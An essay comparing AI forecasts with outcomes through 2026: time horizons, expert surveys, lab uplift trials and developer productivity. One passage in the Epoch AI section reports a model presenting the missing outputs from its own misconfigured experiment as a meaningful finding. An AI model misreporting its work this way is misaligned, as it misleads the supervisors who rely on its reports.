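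In November, AI appeared to be speeding up AI progress far more than the team had expected. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had made the team's most aggressive forecast in August, and even he had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The result therefore carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise for him, almost as many as the Olympiad gold did for the superforecasters.

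The evidence for this surprise is weaker than an exam score. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end most of the surprise would disappear. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI's contribution to AI research went from the scenario's weakest prediction to ahead of schedule in less than a year.

### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

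Ajeya Cotra, who had come third out of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon in 2026. She started from the best model's horizon in January, about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, but she went higher because the trend might have sped up (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

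Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours. That was still below her median, but only one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach it. Even at METR's original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by the end of the year, between her median and her 80th percentile. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours therefore required the faster recent pace to continue.

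The measurement was also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. Fithian found task length a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The jump from five hours to 12 is well above that range, so it probably reflects a real gain, but its size is hard to judge with so few tasks.

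Measuring later models was even harder. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure. That month, Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week. If this refers to 50% success, it would be close to Cotra's original 80th percentile, somewhat longer than she expected in January but shorter than she expected after revising her forecast.

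She had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August she scored them with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Task with about an 80% chance | Status on 13 August | Task with about a 20% chance | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
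| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
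| Game design | Make a two-hour game as good as the worst that people buy | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities were well calibrated, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four from the easier set and one from the harder. By mid-August it had completed three, or four if the mathematics paper counts, which is compatible with good calibration. Her impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, and that several people she respected had told her in January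 that she was too bullish.

The mathematics paper was ambiguous because AI had already settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough for a journal. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs have since removed any doubt that AI can do the mathematics, though it is still in doubt whether AI can explain its results well enough.

Cotra's most dramatic forecast was a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2026, with no humans needed for ideas or implementation. Some forecasters she considered more bullish than herself thought this was too high. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but that it probably could not fully automate AI research. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of December, that would carry only 0.15 bits of surprise for Cotra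 and provide almost no evidence about whether 10% was too high, because most things with a 10% chance don't happen.

### The LEAP panel's time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters about once a month, along with members of the public. Questioning the same people repeatedly can show how their expectations change. In the eighth round, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

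On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and about 90% of the way to the other two forecasts, with more than seven months left. In June, Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of that preview on METR's hardest tasks, so the true horizon has very probably now passed 3.5 hours. The question may still not get a precise answer, because METR has had difficulty testing the newer models.

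Going from 1.5 hours in April to the median expert's forecast of 3.4 in December requires one doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. In effect, the median expert extended the old trend just as a faster one was taking over. Yet the experts expected the old trend to slow soon. At the same rate, the 80% horizon would grow from the forecast 3.4 hours to eight hours by about September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 for that milestone, and the median superforecaster 2028.

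### Who was surprised

The same progress could shock one group of forecasters and disappoint another that had expected much more. In July 2025, AI systems won a gold medal that superforecasters had considered almost impossible by then. That summer, the best SWE-bench Verified score was more than 10 points below what *AI 2027* had forecast. Both results came from the same generation of reasoning models.

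Comparisons between exercises can exaggerate the role of belief, because the XPT's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead and had never seen a reasoning model. Comparisons within an exercise avoid this problem. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, and the superforecasters, who expected less progress, were more surprised by the four AI results, by a total of 6 bits. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

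The groups' forecasts have also been moving closer together. LEAP asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

General forecasting skill offers limited protection from such surprises. Several AI models now forecast about as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, yet a Claude model gave the Riemann proof a 0.05% chance. High expectations also offer limited protection. The AI Digest respondents expected rapid progress and still underestimated revenue by almost half. Kokotajlo, who had found during 2025 that events were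 moving more slowly than in his scenario, was surprised in November 2026 by how much AI was speeding up its own development.

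## Surveys that ask experts for dates

Tournaments mostly ask about the next few years, while surveys also ask researchers when AI will match people at everything. Most of those answers can't be checked yet because the dates are decades away. But if researchers expect a milestone in 2060 and, when asked again a year later, expect it in 2047, AI has probably advanced faster that year than they had thought it would. This is weaker evidence of surprise than a missed forecast, because people may also change their minds when the mood around them changes.

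### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions four times. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone replaces the workers. Another version covers every occupation instead of every task.

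Each respondent gives three dates with a probability for each, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
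| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, shortly before GPT-3, in which researchers also gave 2060, using a slightly different definition. The average date therefore gives no sign that GPT-3 shocked most of the field, though disappointment with other developments may have cancelled out its effect. The 2019 survey also included some people who had answered in 2016. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

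The forecast date for AI being able to do every task then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, but this probably doesn't explain the shift, because authors from the original two venues gave answers very similar to the full sample's.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. On average, the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. A date decades away depends on the pace of progress over the whole period, so a slightly higher estimate of the pace can bring it forward by many years. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later, even though the researchers surveyed in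 2023 expected the final goal sooner than those surveyed in 2016.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again.

Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2022 survey, and 15% in its 2023 survey, so people with strong views about AI might be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this matters much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents. About 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often and expected such machines sooner, so a more representative sample might have given slightly earlier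 dates.

Fewer than 8% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most of the dates are quick guesses by people who know the technology but had rarely considered the question.

### How much the wording matters

If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably also do every job, so experts' dates for the two should be close together. In the 2023 survey, they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that, before asking about all occupations, they had respondents think of one of the last jobs that machines would be able to take over.

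In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to give the number of years until an event reached a stated probability, and the other half to give the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The first group's median answer was 20 years until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task. The second group's median probability was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference comes from the wording.

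The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They can't average the years, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the average answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70 years. Adamczewski also calculated a combined forecast for tasks and occupations, using the median expert instead of the average curve.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
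|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median expert | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He found that people cite the forecast for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so many readers have seen only the earlier date. A single year also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

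We therefore shouldn't put much weight on any one of these dates, but we can compare answers to the same question in different years. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so the shift to earlier dates doesn't depend on which question was asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved one year earlier for tasks and 28 years later for occupations, so those two surveys don't show that AI had been exceeding researchers' expectations before 2022.

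### How the 2016 milestone forecasts turned out

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked experts about 32 narrower milestones, from transcribing speech to writing a top-forty hit. Levermore judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (February 2023) that AI had reached 10 of them, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

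The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score would have been 0.26 if the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to arrive 1.5 times as fast. They therefore judged the overall pace well, but did less well at judging which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would reach 10 of the 32 milestones could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore often rounded their probabilities down.

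He scored only the respondents who were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability. This wording usually produces earlier dates than asking for the probability by a given year. For example, these respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty hit within 10 years, while the other half of the sample, who were asked for probabilities, gave it 27.5%. The other half's shortest forecasts covered 10 years, so nobody could score them until 2026. The 2016 experts may have looked well calibrated partly because only the half whose question favored earlier dates had forecasts that were already due.

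The 2022 survey's forecasts were less accurate. According to Planned Obsolescence, respondents expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so both tasks already counted as feasible when the experts answered.

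In 2023 the respondents greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. They thought the novel was still years away, which put the mathematics in the 2040s or later. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude and Levent Alpöge together proved the Riemann hypothesis.

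None of this tests the date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. The 2023 respondents gave such machines a 10% chance of existing by 2027, so the forecasts will lose almost no credibility if that year passes without them. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its averages can move even if nobody changes their mind. LEAP avoids this problem by returning to the same people. Their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. Many revisions therefore cancelled out in the average. The superforecasters'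 most common answer changed more clearly. In 2025 they most often expected AI to be a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and in 2026 a technology of the century, like electricity.

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

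These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. They also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If that is taken as the chance of AGI by 2100, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating between those dates gives a 50% chance by about 2057.

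In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a median of 2060 for advanced AI and experts 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The definitions differ, and only nine of the 2022 forecasts came from experts on AI itself, so it doesn't follow that the superforecasters have overtaken the experts.

The panel's dates may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated it, although critics had accused him in 2025 of believing the companies' hype.

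### Individuals who moved in both directions

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who had done early work on the ARC puzzles, pushed back his forecast for when AI would be able to do all AI research and development. At the start of that year he gave a 25% chance of this happening by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5's release he lowered these to 15% and 45%, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

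Greenblatt now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that pace would have produced a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026, but Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week that month. If Faisal's figure also refers to 50% success, Greenblatt had revised his forecast toward slower progress just before progress sped up.

In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts for an automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists new data on time horizons among the reasons. The two had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Like Greenblatt, Kokotajlo also changed his forecast partly because of one model. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he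 decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. At one doubling every four months, that decision alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

By November the two were also forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would make a company rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. After METR estimated that AI was speeding up its own development, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Six months earlier, the LEAP experts had given 2050 for a broadly similar milestone. METR's estimate explains part of the difference, but Kokotajlo's dates were already far earlier than the panel's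 before it came out.

### Earlier dates and support for safety research

AI Impacts also asked researchers whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it currently has. The share who said yes was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 came while the expected date for machines that can do every task barely changed. From 2022 to 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose only 2 points. If earlier dates were the main reason researchers wanted more safety work, we would expect the larger rise after 2022. But respondents judged priority relative to the current level, so a steady share can still mean growing support if that level has risen.

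The survey's respondents also answered questions about a version of the alignment problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is concerned that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers apparently saw alignment as important and difficult but not especially urgent.

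## Trials and products that fell short of predictions

Forecasters have sometimes greatly overestimated AI, most clearly when predicting what people would achieve with it rather than how it would score on a test. They can also underestimate what people will achieve with it, as they did with AI companies' revenue in 2025. In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for a written test and for a trial in a real laboratory. Models of the same generation beat the test forecasts by years but fell far short of the forecasts for the laboratory trial.

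### A written test and a real laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix failed experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the solver must pick out all the true ones. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports a median forecast later than 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, only months after the forecasters answered.

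The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the methods. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The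 main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who finished all three core tasks.

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their forecasts. The table shows these alongside the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

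| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast was plainly too high for novices with AI. Only four of the 77 finished the core tasks. If the true rate had been the forecast 27%, about 21 would have finished, and a result of four or fewer would occur about once in a million such trials.

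It is much less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps. Their median forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial had nine successes, so Hong and colleagues could estimate that ratio only very roughly. Their 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI may have made success less likely or may have doubled the chances. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the interval again included no effect. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and the trial is poor evidence that the models were useless.

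Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Superforecasters made more accurate predictions than the virologists here. As in the 2022 tournament, they had expected less than the specialists, which makes forecasts more accurate when less happens. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

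The trial changed some forecasts much more than others. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had previously expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed in 2025, but now expected only 7% to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a big revision to base on one trial, and it could prove as badly timed as Ryan Greenblatt's after GPT-5.

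The 0.3% is also odd because experts in the earlier survey had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virologists. By the time the second group made its forecasts, o3 had done so, yet the group's median was still 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without that condition. The groups were made up of different people and the second used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that forecasters who say a result would alarm them will be alarmed when it arrives.

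### Novices at a computer

A second experiment, also with novices doing biology tasks, found a large benefit from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had worked without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

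This experiment had its own weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it, and another 47 mostly did one long programming task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. But even the effect at the bottom of the interval is much larger than the laboratory trial's best estimate.

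The main difference is that a participant at a computer can submit the model's answer as the finished product and get the same score the model would. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so some participants must have rejected good answers or asked for them badly. In the laboratory, a participant had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the reply and then carry out the advice by hand.

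Experts also write most benchmark questions. They use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, which is a large part of solving the problem. A novice in a laboratory may not know which details those are. On one of the core tasks, the models often got specifics wrong, and the participants were poorly equipped to catch the mistakes. Participants who could not complete all three core tasks failed overall.

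Both results can be right because the forecasts were about different things. The forecasters who underestimated o3 on the virology test were predicting a model's answers, while success for the novices, which forecasters overestimated, depended on other steps as well. Someone who raised their estimate of the danger after the first surprise would have had good reason to lower it somewhat after the second.

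### Software developers who expected to be faster

In the first half of 2025 METR ran a trial with people who knew their work extremely well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. The effect of AI was

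S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who were paid for accuracy, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

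The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but all three groups had predicted a large speedup. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where experts worked on huge projects with exacting standards. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later models.

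It already seems not to apply to later models. In August 2025 METR started a second study with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

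Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although lower pay may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

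Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 50% on the other two. If the programmer withholds those two, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, although the true average is 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This fits METR's explanation, but nobody can measure the speed-up on tasks that programmers never submitted.

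Other methods give much higher numbers but have other problems. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of METR staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer unaided. For the seven people involved, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. They had chosen to use the agent for these tasks, so the figures don't describe their whole jobs.

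METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive chart that would have taken two days without AI, but the chart may not have been worth two days of work. These self-reports may be unreliable, since the programmers studied in 2025 thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

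METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that more recent models cause "material acceleration". That seems right, because the measured change, the direction of the bias and the programmers' reluctance to give up AI all support it. The July 2025 result was a genuine downward surprise, but as a general claim about AI and programming it was out of date within a year.

Faster programming speeds up a software team's work as a whole by a smaller amount. If writing code takes 40% of a team's time and AI makes that part three times as fast, the team's total time falls by only 27%. Other parts of the work may also grow. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had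 all grown several times faster than individual output.

### Older promises

AI also has a long history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2026, 41 years after his deadline, machines still can't do most physical work, and they fall short in many office jobs. A few years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997, about thirty years late. With the proofs of 2026, computers had indisputably met the theorem prediction too, nearly sixty years after its deadline.

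Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. AI programs can match radiologists at finding particular conditions in particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and many struggle to recruit enough. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account of the technology is fair, but his original remark was bad career advice because radiologists also decide which scans to do, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

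Companies have repeatedly announced dates for self-driving cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels for 2021, but closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in one city, each carrying an employee. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, came closest. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, three years after Brin's date, and by early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

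None of these forecasters gave a probability, so their surprise can't be measured in bits. The companies also had investors to persuade and engineers to recruit, and some of their dates were closer to advertising than to forecasts. These predictions are famous because they failed, so they are a biased sample. They do show that people can expect too much of a technology they know well, since Simon and Hinton were among the best-informed people alive.

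### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Current models are still much less capable of useful work than their benchmark scores suggest. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of benchmark results.

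Epoch AI had run a similar test a month earlier. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a list of things they would expect from a colleague and scored it by the percentage of items it satisfied. The best models averaged 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this is not two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have satisfied the easier items, and an employee who submitted any of these results would have had to revise it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A supervisor would have had to check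 the set-up to discover the error, and such checking is much of the work automation is supposed to save.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for one in the same style. In the same month, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models were winning more than 90% of their games at the basic level of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game. Six months earlier, models had struggled to win. No program can check whether a chart is clear in the way it can check who won a game.

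Benchmarks built from paid work only partly close this gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index, one of the three, uses real freelance projects. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent in October 2025 did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

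The remaining faults have also become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important areas where it was well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. This standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and so, as he points out, most actual jobs.

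### Failures of capability and delays in use

An AI system can disappoint because it isn't good enough, or because people haven't yet learned to use it well or changed their work to suit it. To tell which cause applies, it helps to ask whether a better model, or different people using the same model, would have changed the result.

Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do everyone's job by 1985 failed because the machines were not capable enough, and the early dates for self-driving cars were missed for the same reason. Since 2020, the spread of driverless taxis has been limited more by deployment, as Waymo has had to map cities, build fleets and satisfy regulators one place at a time. Both capability and deployment also matter in radiology, where even a program that read every scan perfectly would leave the rest of the job to a person.

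In less than a year, AI tools went from slowing METR's programmers down to probably speeding them up, while the tools changed from assistants that suggest code to agents that carry out whole tasks. This suggests that the first result was mostly a failure of capability, although the programmers had also had more practice by then. Epoch AI's test also suggests a failure of capability. When Fable 5.1 became able to make acceptable basic charts, Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Slow habits are not holding back an organisation that adopts AI this readily, so the models must have been unable to do the other tasks.

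This readiness extends beyond AI researchers. In an Epoch AI survey of American workers, one in five said AI now did most or all of some task that they or their team used to give to another person. Use of AI is therefore spreading, mostly through tasks small enough to check, while models still fail at complete jobs.

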